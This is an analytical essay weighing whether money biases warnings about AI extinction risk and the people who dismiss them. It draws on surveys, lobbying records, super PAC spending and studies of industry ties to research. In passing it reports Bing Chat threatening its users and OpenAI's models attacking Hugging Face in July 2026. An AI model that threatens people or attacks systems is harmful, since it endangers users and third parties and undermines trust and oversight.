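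The difference in wording can explain the gap between the two surveys. A change of mood can't easily explain it, because both surveys ran in the same year. Suppose 100 researchers all think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and is almost certain to spread misinformation. If someone asks for the probability of extinction, all 100 will say 5%. If someone asks for their single greatest worry, most may name misinformation, which is already happening, and perhaps nobody will name extinction.

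An open question also draws varied answers, so each category gets a small share. The London team used 51 categories and counted fears about alignment and control (4.0%) separately from existential risk, though someone who worries about losing control of AI could have been placed in either. Even together, the two come to at most 7.4%, so extinction is not what most AI researchers worry about first.

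A closed question has the opposite problem, because people who have never thought about extinction must give a number. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a million-fold depending on how the researchers asked. The low estimates came from people who had first seen examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts replies that someone who meant a tiny probability would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%, and that it knows of only one study that found this effect. The reply is decent, but it doesn't show that 5% is a considered estimate.

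The London survey team invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4%. The team acknowledges that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. Neither survey measures opinion precisely, but together they suggest that many AI researchers think a catastrophe is possible and that few think about it much.

Like AI Impacts, the London survey did not find that industry researchers were more worried. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that about the same share of researchers in academia and industry named existential risk. Researchers at firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI, and more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%). If companies were teaching their staff to exaggerate the danger, one would expect the reverse.

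But "industry" in these surveys includes staff at every kind of firm, and only a small share of them work at frontier AI companies. In July, 1,171 staff at those companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". We can't tell from this whether frontier AI staff are more or less worried than academics, because we don't know how many of their colleagues saw the statement and declined to sign.

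Opinion has probably shifted since these surveys. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 35% chose slower while 39% chose faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions, so their figures don't establish a trend.

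### Do people who study the danger for a living rate it higher?

The accusation about livelihood targets a smaller group, whose members do rate the danger higher than some other forecasters. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues describe, 15 specialists in existential risk gave a median chance of 4.75% that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. That is more than 12 times the median of 0.38% given by the study's 88 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events.

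Specialists may give higher estimates of the danger than superforecasters because a salary makes people exaggerate, because people who already think the danger is large choose to study it, or because specialists know something that superforecasters don't. The best way to tell would be to ask researchers for an estimate before they apply for their first grant and then compare how the successful and unsuccessful applicants' estimates change, but none of these surveys did that.

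The AI Impacts results limit how much of the worry the accusation can explain. Only about 10% of the 2023 respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so the worry extends well beyond people who make a living from it.

### Warnings from before the companies existed

Alexander's second argument is that the heads of AI companies were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. The best example is Dario Amodei, who in October 2013 joined Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in a discussion of how to keep superintelligent AI from destroying humanity. Amodei didn't work in technology at the time. OpenAI was founded two years later, and Anthropic more than seven years later.

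By 2017 Amodei worked at OpenAI, on a two-person safety team with the researcher Paul Christiano. He told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped AI organisations could cooperate as more of them joined the field. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested that OpenAI might form a coalition with other labs to avoid a catastrophic arms race. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to how to raise more money.

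Amodei can't have invented this worry to sell Claude. But Alexander's claim is too broad, because it doesn't fit Sam Altman and Shane Legg, whose early warnings date from around the time they co-founded OpenAI and DeepMind.

Money can still have an influence later, even if a person's views were sincere at first. Drug companies' money made Morganroth prominent without changing his opinion of heart drugs, and investors may have done something similar for Amodei. He would probably have worried about AI without them, but fewer people would have heard about it.

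Money could also have influenced Amodei's views about what to do. Yudkowsky, who took part in the same 2013 discussion, now argues that nobody should build superintelligent AI. Amodei decided that a careful company should be among those at the frontier, and that decision has made him a billionaire. His financial interest is a better reason to doubt the decision than to doubt his fear of AI, but we can't tell from the early record whether the decision was right.

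### People who left

Alexander also points to people who no longer have a company to promote, or never had one. He writes that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. That is wrong about Hinton, who quit a job at Google in 2023, as Alexander mentions in the same paragraph. Google owns DeepMind, so Hinton worked for a frontier AI company until the month he signed the extinction statement. He is better evidence as someone who left, because he has kept warning about AI since Google stopped paying him.

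Daniel Kokotajlo took a clearer financial risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although the refusal could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI dropped its threat to former employees' shares after the press reported it, but Kokotajlo couldn't have counted on that. He then founded a nonprofit that warns about AI. (He and Alexander later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity, so Alexander isn't a detached judge of the matter either.)

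Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before its shares began trading. Alexander estimates that Coxon was likely giving up millions of dollars, which is plausible. Employees who leave often keep the shares they have already earned and lose the rest, so how much he lost depends on the terms of his shares. If he kept some, calling for a pause in AI development would still have put their value at risk.

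These statements go against the speakers' own interests, so they deserve extra weight. But the speakers aren't a representative sample of insiders. People who think the danger is serious have a reason to resign that their calmer colleagues don't, and an engineer who leaves Anthropic unworried is unlikely to make the news. Three resignations, or the dozens that Alexander mentions, are good evidence that some insiders believe the warnings, but they can't show how common the belief is.

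Some people who stayed have said equally awkward things. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on testing whether its alignment methods fail. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. It's hard to see that as a pitch to investors two months before a stock market listing. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

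Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" and said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but express fear in private. That is the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings were advertising. Coxon's word alone can't settle whether this is true, but internal messages, which sometimes come out in lawsuits, could.

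### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the distraction accusation in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits, and then reported how much various dangers worried them.

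Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it without making them less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern. The researchers had registered their plans before seeing the results, so they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterward.

This is strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and that fear of extinction uses it up. It is weaker evidence about legislators, since a committee has limited hours however worried its members are. A few headlines also could not reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

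In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the accusation into four steps. Talk of existential risk is supposed to increase investment in AI, let executives dominate policy, turn public discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to legislate for future systems instead of present ones. For each step, they ask whether it happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it took attention away from present harms.

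They find most of the links unsupported. Google searches for AI ethics held steady or rose as worry about extinction grew, and AI ethics organisations kept receiving funding. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at preventing catastrophes. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They accept that some distraction is possible, since work on one danger can reduce work on another.

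Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he has a stake in the paper's conclusion. Readers can check its examples, but not what would have happened if nobody had talked about extinction. Interest in AI ethics might have grown faster. Chuck Schumer's Senate forums or the British government's 2023 summit might have spent more time on discrimination. The attention data make a large distraction unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

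### What the companies lobbied for

The accusation of regulatory capture is about how companies deal with governments, so their lobbying is better evidence than their speeches. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied quite differently.

California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. That threshold would have spared almost every startup. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, though they should have liked it if they wanted demanding rules to keep out rivals. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government, though Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing system the year before.

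Anthropic first asked for changes to California's SB 1047, including less enforcement before any harm had occurred. After the bill's sponsor made many of them, Amodei wrote to Newsom in August 2024 that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic's lobbying weakened the bill and then slightly helped its chances. This supports critics who expect companies to weaken rules much more than it supports critics who expect them to demand strict ones.

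Anthropic's support for SB 53 in 2025 was firmer. The bill, which covered safety plans and incident reports, put its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it's hard to see how it would shut out startups. Complying would take little extra work for Anthropic, which already published a safety plan, and more for large rivals that didn't. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to support the law, but the public might well want it too.

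OpenAI asked California to accept certain other agreements in place of SB 53. That request is closer to attempted regulatory capture than anything in Anthropic's record on the bill, but OpenAI wanted a lighter rule.

The industry's money has also gone to opposing political groups. Anthropic has given $40 million, about 0.25% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards on AI. Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have funded a rival group, Leading the Future, which opposes most state regulation of AI. Brockman's funding would be odd if the warnings were the industry's joint plan for regulation.

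The best case for capture rests on Anthropic's more recent proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed requiring frontier companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside them. Under his proposal, governments could block dangerous training runs, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks again called this "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

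A waiting period would slow whichever company was ahead, which is often Anthropic. But the proposals would also raise the cost of reaching the frontier, and a company with Anthropic's revenue could afford that more easily than a newcomer. Amodei may well be asking for rules that are good for both the public and Anthropic, and Sacks's label doesn't show that any of them would harm the public.

### The training delay

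In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Sacks had asked in September why worried companies didn't simply slow down, and the delay was at least a partial answer.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two or three days. The effect can be this small because Anthropic's competitors continue their work and Anthropic itself is still doing smaller-scale research.

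The estimate is about how much the delay improves safety, whereas the test of Anthropic's sincerity is how much the company gives up by delaying. A company could lose customers during a six-week delay if a rival releases a better model, but it could lose very little if it needed the time anyway. Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market listing, when new shareholders might have objected. The delay is modest evidence that Anthropic will give up something for its beliefs. A longer delay that let a competitor take the lead would be much better evidence.

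### Do warnings sell AI?

For the warnings to work as advertising, they would have to raise sales or valuations. Researchers could test this by comparing a company's share price with those of similar AI companies in the hours after each of many warnings. They could also show two groups of business customers an announcement of the same product, with a warning about catastrophe in only one version, and see which group would pay more. A leaked marketing plan that recommended talking about extinction would be more direct evidence.

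None of this evidence seems to exist. Anthropic's shares have traded only since 19 November 2026, so there has been little time to study their price. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, just as talk of extinction became common. But Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT more likely caused both, by impressing investors and alarming other people. They know of no evidence that talk of extinction attracted investment.

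OpenAI's treatment of its own staff also fits the accusation poorly. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety. A company that profits from fear should welcome such warnings. OpenAI might still like vague warnings from Altman and dislike specific ones from engineers, so advertising could explain some of the warnings, even if not all of them.

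### A verdict on each accusation

The claim that AI companies' warnings are advertising is unproven, and the warnings did not originate that way. Executives may still have noticed that frightening claims attract attention, and a company's warning about the power of its own newest model deserves the most suspicion.

The accusation of distraction is mostly wrong about the public. Nobody has properly tested it on legislators, who have less time to spare, so a small effect on them remains possible.

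Sacks's version of the regulatory capture argument fits the record badly, since most large AI companies fought the strictest bill. Companies have tried to loosen the rules, which deserves more attention than it gets from people who think the warnings are a plot to tighten them. Amodei's 2026 proposals are still only proposals, and the test will be which exemptions Anthropic asks for if Congress takes them up.

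The accusation that specialists' livelihoods bias their warnings is the hardest to dismiss. Specialists rate the danger higher than superforecasters do, and the surveys can't separate the effect of a salary from the beliefs that led someone to take the job. This gives readers a reason to discount agreement among grantees of the same few donors, but it can't explain why thousands of other AI researchers, when asked, also put the chance of a catastrophe well above zero.

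## What do defenders say about the interests of those who dismiss the risk?

Defenders of AI risk research respond to accusations of financial interest by saying that the people who dismiss the risk have the most to gain. People who build, sell or invest in AI could lose money if governments decide that it is dangerous. Regulation could delay their products, and a halt to training new models would leave chipmakers with fewer orders.

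In its strongest form, this accusation needs fewer assumptions than the claim that the warnings are advertising. Anyone who makes that claim has to explain how a company profits from saying that its product might kill people. Defenders only have to suppose that AI companies will play down the harm, as cigarette and oil companies did. Doubt alone can delay regulation, and an AI company often controls the evidence that could settle the matter. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, complain that Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its cause.

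### Yampolskiy and Baum on the sceptics

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, makes one of the fullest versions of the accusation. He argues that people whose careers, funding and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development will find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. He says they fear that one concession will lead to others, such as costly safety work, slower progress or even a ban. When one article described how someone might build a malicious AI on purpose, some senior researchers told its authors they worried about its effect on research funding.

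Yampolskiy calls the sceptics "very smart, ethical human beings" and doesn't accuse them of lying. Conflict of interest is only the last of six explanations he gives for their views, after others such as expertise in the wrong branch of AI and not having read the literature. He quotes Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. The remark also applies to safety researchers, whose salaries depend on the danger being real. All six explanations assume that the sceptics are mistaken. That would be Bulverism, which is explaining why someone is wrong without showing that they are, if Yampolskiy didn't also answer their arguments one by one.

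Yampolskiy also tries to separate legitimate doubt from "AI risk denial," which he defines as unwarranted doubt that contradicts a scientific consensus and compares to denying climate change. But the consensus he describes is mainly among people who work on AI safety, many of whom chose the field because they were already worried. He is more careful about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), where he prefers "skepticism" because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet.

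Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, warned in 2018 that doubt about superintelligence could become a political tool. He thought that most of the doubt at that time was honest, but that large companies could develop a strong profit motive to spread it. Yampolskiy adopts Baum's distinction between intellectual scepticism, which aims at the truth, and politicized scepticism, which has some other motive. The same argument can be both at different times. A professor may doubt the danger for good reasons, and a lobbyist may then quote the professor because the doubt is convenient. The lobbyist's motive is no reason to distrust the professor, though it may explain why the argument is so widely known.

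### Big Tech and Big Tobacco

Defenders often support the accusation with figures from a study that had little to do with extinction. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) asked whether technology companies could distort research on AI ethics, such as work on fairness. They took four reasons for an industry to fund universities from the history of tobacco: to look responsible, to influence what universities do, to influence what scientists study, and to find sympathetic academics it can use. They then looked for signs of each in the behaviour of 14 large technology companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI.

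To measure company funding, they listed the research faculty in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley and searched for each professor's funding and past jobs. They counted a grant or award from one of the companies as a direct tie. The category of any tie also included a graduate fellowship, consultancy or internship at any point in the professor's career. Many professors could not be classified because they had published too little about themselves.

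| Faculty | Number | Direct tie, among those with known funding | Any tie, among those with known funding | Any tie, among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 52% | 84% | 47% |
| Those working on AI | 135 | 58% | 88% | 56% |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics | 49 | 58% | 97% | 65% |

The 97% figure represents 32 of 33 people. The share among all 49 is at least 65%, but its exact value is unknown. Direct ties were no more common among people who wrote about ethics than among AI researchers in general, so the companies may simply have been paying for AI research, some of it by people who also wrote about ethics.

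The study shows that ties to the industry were very common, but it doesn't show that they changed anyone's conclusions. Barnes and Bero could compare reviews of passive smoking by authors with and without tobacco money. Abdalla and Abdalla didn't compare what the professors wrote, and with only one ethics author known to have no tie, they would have had almost no one to compare the others with. They also say they can't prove the companies intended to influence anyone, because the tobacco industry's intentions became known only when lawsuits made its documents public.

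They admit the comparison is imperfect, since most people think technology has done more good than harm. They chose it partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction", because colleagues who read early drafts couldn't see how funding might influence research. That may be good teaching, but it means some of the comparison's force comes from how people feel about cigarettes. Their most telling example is probably Google, which evidently saw a funder's interest as a reason for doubt, at least when the funder was another company. It dismissed a critical group's research because the group had taken money from Oracle, a rival.

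They also mention that the Vector Institute, an AI centre in Toronto, had a Google vice president on its faculty. This was presumably Geoffrey Hinton, who held that rank before he left Google. His tie to Google didn't stop him from becoming alarmed, though it may have delayed his saying so in public.

In 2025, defenders of AI risk research began to use these figures themselves. Casper and colleagues reproduced one of the study's charts. Hiscott (2025) reported in *Smokescreen* that 88% of AI faculty and 97% of ethics faculty at a few prestigious universities had taken money from Big Tech or worked for it, but did not mention that both percentages cover only faculty whose funding is known. *Smokescreen* appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine launched by the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement.

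The figures support the defenders less than this use suggests. The list of companies includes OpenAI, so a professor with an OpenAI grant to study catastrophic risk would count as tied to the industry. Someone who thinks companies pay for alarm could therefore cite the same 97%. Hiscott concedes part of this, noting that executives might overstate the danger so that regulators rely on them for guidance.

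### A call for evidence with undisclosed ties

In September 2024, while Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign California's SB 1047, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a short proposal on how to regulate AI. They wrote that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard before governments passed "highly committal policy". The only affiliations listed in the proposal were universities and research institutes.

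Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 also had ties to companies that future rules might affect. Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta. The other four had each co-founded at least one company: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together.ai), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale) and Gaël Varoquaux (Probabl). In October 2024 the group added a note saying that several of them had "unlisted affiliations" and that the views were their own. The note didn't name the people or the companies, so a legislator couldn't learn from it that one of the group was a Meta executive.

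That was a failure of disclosure, and by the National Academies' standard it would be one even if the ties had no effect on the text. It is weaker evidence that the companies shaped the proposal. Twelve of the 17 were not on Casper and colleagues' list, and the proposal asked for more research on extreme risks and more transparency from developers, which isn't what one would expect from an industry trying to hide a danger. When many of the same researchers published a fuller proposal in July 2025, they listed their company ties, including Li's and Stoica's. They also warned that industries such as tobacco had used calls for evidence to justify doing nothing. The fuller proposal addressed much of the complaint, though it wasn't a direct reply.

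Casper and colleagues also quote three demands for more evidence and ask readers to guess who made them. One came from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and one from a physicist who argued against action on climate change in 1990. The three sound alike, but an honest person who thinks the evidence is thin will say much the same thing as a lobbyist. The tobacco companies' demands were dishonest because the companies privately accepted the evidence they publicly questioned. Showing that AI companies are doing the same would require internal documents in which they accept a danger that they deny in public.

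A better part of their case doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If governments wait for evidence before they require companies to document and report risks, much of the evidence will never exist, because only the companies can produce it. Readers can judge that argument without knowing who paid for it. (Casper and colleagues have an interest here as well, since a government that orders more study of AI risks will need researchers like them.)

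### Leading the Future

Election records provide the clearest evidence of money on this side. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Fortune (2025) reported that it began in August 2025 with $100 million, but part of that sum seems to have been only pledged. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's tracker, shows that the main committee has raised $75.1 million.

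Four people gave almost all of the money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, contributed $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna contributed $12.5 million each. The tracker's total for the network is $80.8 million, but this probably counts $5 million twice, because NOTUS reports that the main committee passed that amount to an affiliate. An allied nonprofit, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors, so the total could also be higher.

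The network has spent $37.6 million for and against candidates in 50 races. It spent the most, $8.2 million, to defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's law on frontier AI safety and was running for Congress. The rival network Public First, which Anthropic backs, spent even more to support him. Bores lost the primary in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. In the November general election, the network's side lost the competitive race on which it had spent the most, and the network ended the campaign with just over $20 million.

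Neither network seems to have found the public easy to persuade. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of their combined direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

OpenAI denies any part in this. Its *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company has given nothing to any super PAC and that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* replies that Chris Lehane, who runs the company's policy work, was among those who advised on setting up the network. The Brockmans originally promised $50 million, according to Yildirim's *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (2026). At the end of September,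 Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second half. Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (2026) credits pressure from employees. Many of them presumably own shares that lighter regulation might make more valuable, so their objections don't fit the idea that people with a stake in AI will always resist rules.

The donations are strong evidence that some investors will spend heavily to avoid strict state laws. They also weaken Andreessen's complaint about "bootleggers", because an investor in AI startups who spends $25 million to keep regulation light also expects to profit from the law.

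But someone who opposes a state law may still fear AI and want Congress to make the rules. The election filings also cover only campaign spending, so we can't learn from them whether anyone has paid a scientist to doubt that AI is dangerous.

### Sceptics with a stake in AI

Several prominent sceptics run AI companies or invest in them. Andrew Ng, who called licensing a dumb idea, runs a fund that helps start AI companies. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should keep to existing rules until they understood what risks AI added to those of other computer systems. His reason was that the discussion still rested on "research questions and hypotheticals", which became less convincing after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

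Yann LeCun, the best-known scientist among those who dismiss the risk, led AI research at Meta for years and left at the end of 2025 to start a company called Advanced Machine Intelligence. He thinks language models are a dead end and that more capable AI will need to learn how the physical world works. His company is trying to build AI that does this. He therefore has a commercial reason to say that language models are limited, and their limits are also one of his reasons for not fearing them.

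The timing counts in LeCun's favour, though, because he was already calling language models a dead end while Meta, his employer, was spending heavily on them. His confidence that people will be able to control future AI, by contrast, suited Meta then and suits his own company now. A reader who can't judge his technical arguments therefore has more reason to discount his reassurance about control than his criticism of language models.

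### The same test for both sides

Many sceptics, like many of the people who warn about AI, held their views before there was much money in them. In 2009 the main American association of AI researchers asked a panel to consider whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. Yampolskiy quotes its conclusion, which was sceptical of both a sudden "intelligence explosion" and any large-scale loss of control. Eric Horvitz, who convened the panel, worked at Microsoft, but neither DeepMind nor OpenAI existed yet, so the members can't have been protecting the value of today's AI companies. Their scepticism deserves the same credit for sincerity as Dario Amodei's worries in 2013, though it is poor evidence about current AI, which they had never seen.

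Other sceptics have no obvious stake in AI companies, so the accusation about profit doesn't apply to them, though they may have reputations to defend. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers at Princeton, argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI aren't meaningful, because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. Timnit Gebru, who regards the warnings as a distraction, wants more regulation of AI companies.

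Andreessen Horowitz could still promote sceptics who already agree with it, as drug companies did with researchers whose views suited them. That would be a reason to give less weight to how often people hear the sceptics' view.

If a stake in AI made people dismiss the danger, researchers in industry should worry about it less than academics do. The surveys offer only slight evidence of this. The London team found that researchers at firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much. Academics are also an imperfect comparison group if most of them have ties to the industry too.

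### What remains after both sides are discounted

The hypothetical company with 100 models, 20 of them dangerous, shows how little information two interested parties can provide together. Suppose someone who gains by warning says a model is dangerous, and someone who loses by warning examines it independently and says nothing. With the same invented figures as before, the warning alone would raise the chance of danger from 20% to 27%, and the other person's silence would then lower it to 19%. A reader who knew how both had responded would learn almost nothing new, and would have to look for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting either of them.

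The views of people with less at stake don't settle the dispute. Academic AI researchers gave a much higher chance of catastrophe than superforecasters did, though the two groups answered different questions, which probably explains some of the gap. The academics also have more to lose if people come to fear AI, so financial interest can't easily explain their higher estimate. Money may make the public argument louder and more bitter, but people would still disagree about the danger without it.

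Agreement deserves more weight when it comes from people with opposed interests. Bommasani and colleagues wanted strong evidence before governments passed demanding laws, and Casper and colleagues thought waiting for it was a mistake. Yet both groups want AI developers to tell outsiders more about their models and the risks they find. That recommendation could mean extra work and unwelcome publicity for the firms of the five researchers with company ties.

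## Has money been shown to shape research on AI?

Money can influence what researchers conclude, what they study and whose work gets attention. Studies of AI and social media research have found that company money is associated with particular topics and more attention, but they can't show that the money caused either. No published study seems to have compared the conclusions of AI risk papers by funder. People who say that money has or hasn't slanted those conclusions are therefore relying on evidence from medical and tobacco research, or on what they know of the people involved.

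### Social media research

The closest thing to a proper measurement is a study of social media research, a field where scientists also depend on a few companies for data. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four of their sister journals. For each of the papers' 1,210 authors, they looked for years in which Meta, Google, Microsoft or X had employed the author, funded them or had staff who co-wrote a paper with them. They used a public database of publications and the companies' grant announcements, and checked every funding and employment tie by hand.

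They counted a paper as having a tie if at least one author had such a link within the journal's disclosure period, which is three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*.

| What the paper or public records show | Share of the 295 papers |
|---|---|
| A company employee is among the authors | 8% |
| The authors declare a competing interest | 13% |
| The paper reveals a tie somewhere | 20% |
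| Public records reveal a tie, whether or not the paper does | 49% |

In 227 of the papers, the authors explicitly declared that they had no competing interests. Public records showed a tie for 42% of those.

This measure is broad, since a tie counts even if the paper has nothing to do with that company's platform. The most common tie was having co-written a paper with a company employee, which is a much weaker link than a salary. One author with a tie is also enough to count the whole paper, even if it has ten authors, and only 21% of the authors had any tie. So the 49% doesn't mean that companies paid for half of the research.

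Bak-Coleman and colleagues think their count of papers with company ties is low, because it includes a grant only if the company announced it or the researcher mentioned it in a publication. To estimate how much funding this misses, they read the CVs of academics who had edited the papers. Public records showed only 14%, or about one-seventh, of the years of company funding they found for these editors. Many of the missing grants may have gone to people already in the count, and the true share of papers with ties can't be seven times as high. The method also misses shareholdings, consulting work and unrestricted gifts.

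Editors and reviewers had ties too. Of 80 academics who had edited papers in the sample, 34% had a tie, and none of the published papers disclosed it. Among papers handled by editors with ties, 11% were by the editor's own recent co-authors, compared with none for editors without ties. Among 82 reviewers who let the journals name them, 30% had a tie. If anonymous reviewers resemble the named ones, about 80% of the papers had a tie among their authors, editors or reviewers. The paper describes the remaining fifth as independent of industry influence. That goes further than the evidence, because a reviewer who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee has a tie but may not have influenced anything on Microsoft's behalf.

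The companies' support also went mostly to a small group. The top 10% of authors had 79% of the total, counted by adding up each author's years of support from each company. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie to a company. The study can't show whether companies seek out prominent researchers or access to company data makes researchers prominent.

To look for an effect on topics, the team sorted the papers into five groups by their shared references. Ties were about as common as expected in papers on mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis. They were unusually common in papers on why people share misinformation, and rare in papers on platform dynamics. Misinformation studies often test whether people will share false headlines, which directs attention to users, whereas studies of platform dynamics are more likely to find harm in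 how the platform works. Coca-Cola's funding of research on physical inactivity similarly directed attention to people's behaviour rather than to its drinks.

Papers with ties also got about twice as much attention on average, in citations, news stories and policy documents. This could be because the authors had exclusive data or were already well known, or because companies publicised the work.

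None of this shows that ties changed anyone's findings, because the study did not compare what papers with and without ties concluded about the same question. Outsiders can't rerun the analysis either, since the team withheld its data to protect the individuals in it. (The authors do disclose their own ties. Google and Meta paid for accommodation at conferences that two of them attended, and those two belong to a research centre that has taken money from Microsoft.)

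The percentages don't apply to AI risk research. A researcher at Anthropic normally lists Anthropic on the paper, so hidden ties may be less of a problem. But outsiders depend on companies in a similar way, because they need a company's permission to study its unreleased models, much as they need Meta's permission to run an experiment across Facebook. The CV check also suggests that counting ties in AI research from acknowledgements alone could miss some.

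It is harder to say which topics an AI company would rather avoid. One candidate is addiction to chatbots, since a company can earn more from users who keep coming back. *Brainrot* (2026) searched for keywords on risks ranging from toxic language to chemical weapons in the technical documents that leading American and Chinese companies published between 2022 and 2025. It argues that addiction and deskilling (people losing abilities because they leave the work to AI) are overlooked. Commercial interest could explain this, but so could the difficulty of testing for either risk before a model goes on sale.

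### Machine learning and language research

Studies of AI research have mostly counted ties to companies without examining what the papers concluded. Hagendorff and Meding, who found almost no conflict-of-interest statements in machine learning papers, searched 10,772 papers from three big conferences between 2015 and 2019. The acknowledgements named a company in 15% to 20% of the papers by purely academic teams. That share showed no clear trend, but the share of papers with both university and company authors rose by 3.6 percentage points a year. Company papers mentioned social impact no less often than academic ones, which is a small point in the companies' favour. These figures are dated, since they predate ChatGPT.

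A more recent count covers natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) found that 28% of 58,687 papers had at least one author with a company affiliation. The share stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still more than a third in 2024. Over the whole period, the share was 35% at EMNLP, one of the field's most prestigious conferences, and 18% at workshops. Bosten and Kleinberg count any company affiliation as a conflict of interest, but say that such a conflict isn't a problem in itself.

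Even researchers with no tie to a company often depend on what companies make. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) read 100 papers from the EMNLP 2022 conference. Only 44 had an author from industry, but 87 used a pre-trained model, and companies produce nearly all of those. Aitken and colleagues say this does not prove capture, which would take evidence of intent or of what researchers would have done otherwise. They also found that 94% of the academic papers came with public code, compared with 75% of the industry papers, so readers were less able to check the industry work, where the financial interest is more obvious.

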